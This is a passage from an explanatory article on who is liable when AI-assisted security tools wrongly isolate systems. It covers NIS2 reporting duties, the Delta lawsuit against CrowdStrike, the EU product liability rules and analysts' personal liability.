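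NIS2 requires measures that are proportionate to the risk and take account of the state of the art, including plans for handling incidents and keeping the business running. It does not require a person to approve each containment action. If a board approves "AI-assisted response" without learning that the tool can isolate the payroll server, its approval is only nominal, much like that of an analyst who accepts verdicts without reading them.

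The directive's definition of an incident does not require an attacker. If a tool wrongly isolates systems and severely disrupts a service, the organisation may have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

American guidance is more permissive. The examples NIST published with its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 in 2024 include both security software that contains incidents automatically and responders who choose the action themselves. The framework is voluntary for private companies, which can choose either approach.

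### Who answers for an algorithm's mistake

Under NIS2, the organisation answers to the regulator for its security measures, even if it bought the tool or hired another company to run its SOC. It can't defend itself by pointing out that the algorithm made the decision. Whether it can recover its losses from the vendor depends largely on the contract, which often caps the vendor's liability.

A lawsuit over the CrowdStrike outage is testing how far such caps hold. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about 500 million dollars, sued CrowdStrike in the US state of Georgia, and in May 2025 a judge allowed its claim of gross negligence to proceed. That case concerns an untested update, and a court might treat a reasonable but wrong classification by a detection model quite differently. Because every detector makes some mistakes, a customer would probably have to show that the vendor had been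 careless in building or testing the model.

New EU rules on product liability help private individuals more than companies. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured because of a defective security tool could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. A company that lost a day's business could not use these rules. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI, but dropped it in 2025.

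An individual analyst's liability depends mainly on national employment and public law. In Germany, the state generally compensates outsiders for a public official's negligence and can recover the money from the official only for gross negligence or intent. This should partly reassure the CERT staff who worried about liability for a post that their filter had hidden, but it doesn't settle whether the CERT had a duty to find the post.

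The hardest unsettled question is whether it is more careless to wait for approval or to act without it. A regulator could ask why a SOC waited for approval during a ransomware attack that spread in 20 minutes, when automatic containment was available, or why nobody had to approve a shutdown that proved wrongful. The SOC is in a better position if it recorded its reasons beforehand, including the costs it assumed for each kind of mistake and the name of the manager who accepted them.

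If a log shows only that an analyst approved a wrong action, she looks responsible for the whole decision. The log should also show what evidence the tool displayed, how many other cases were waiting, and whether she had the authority to refuse.
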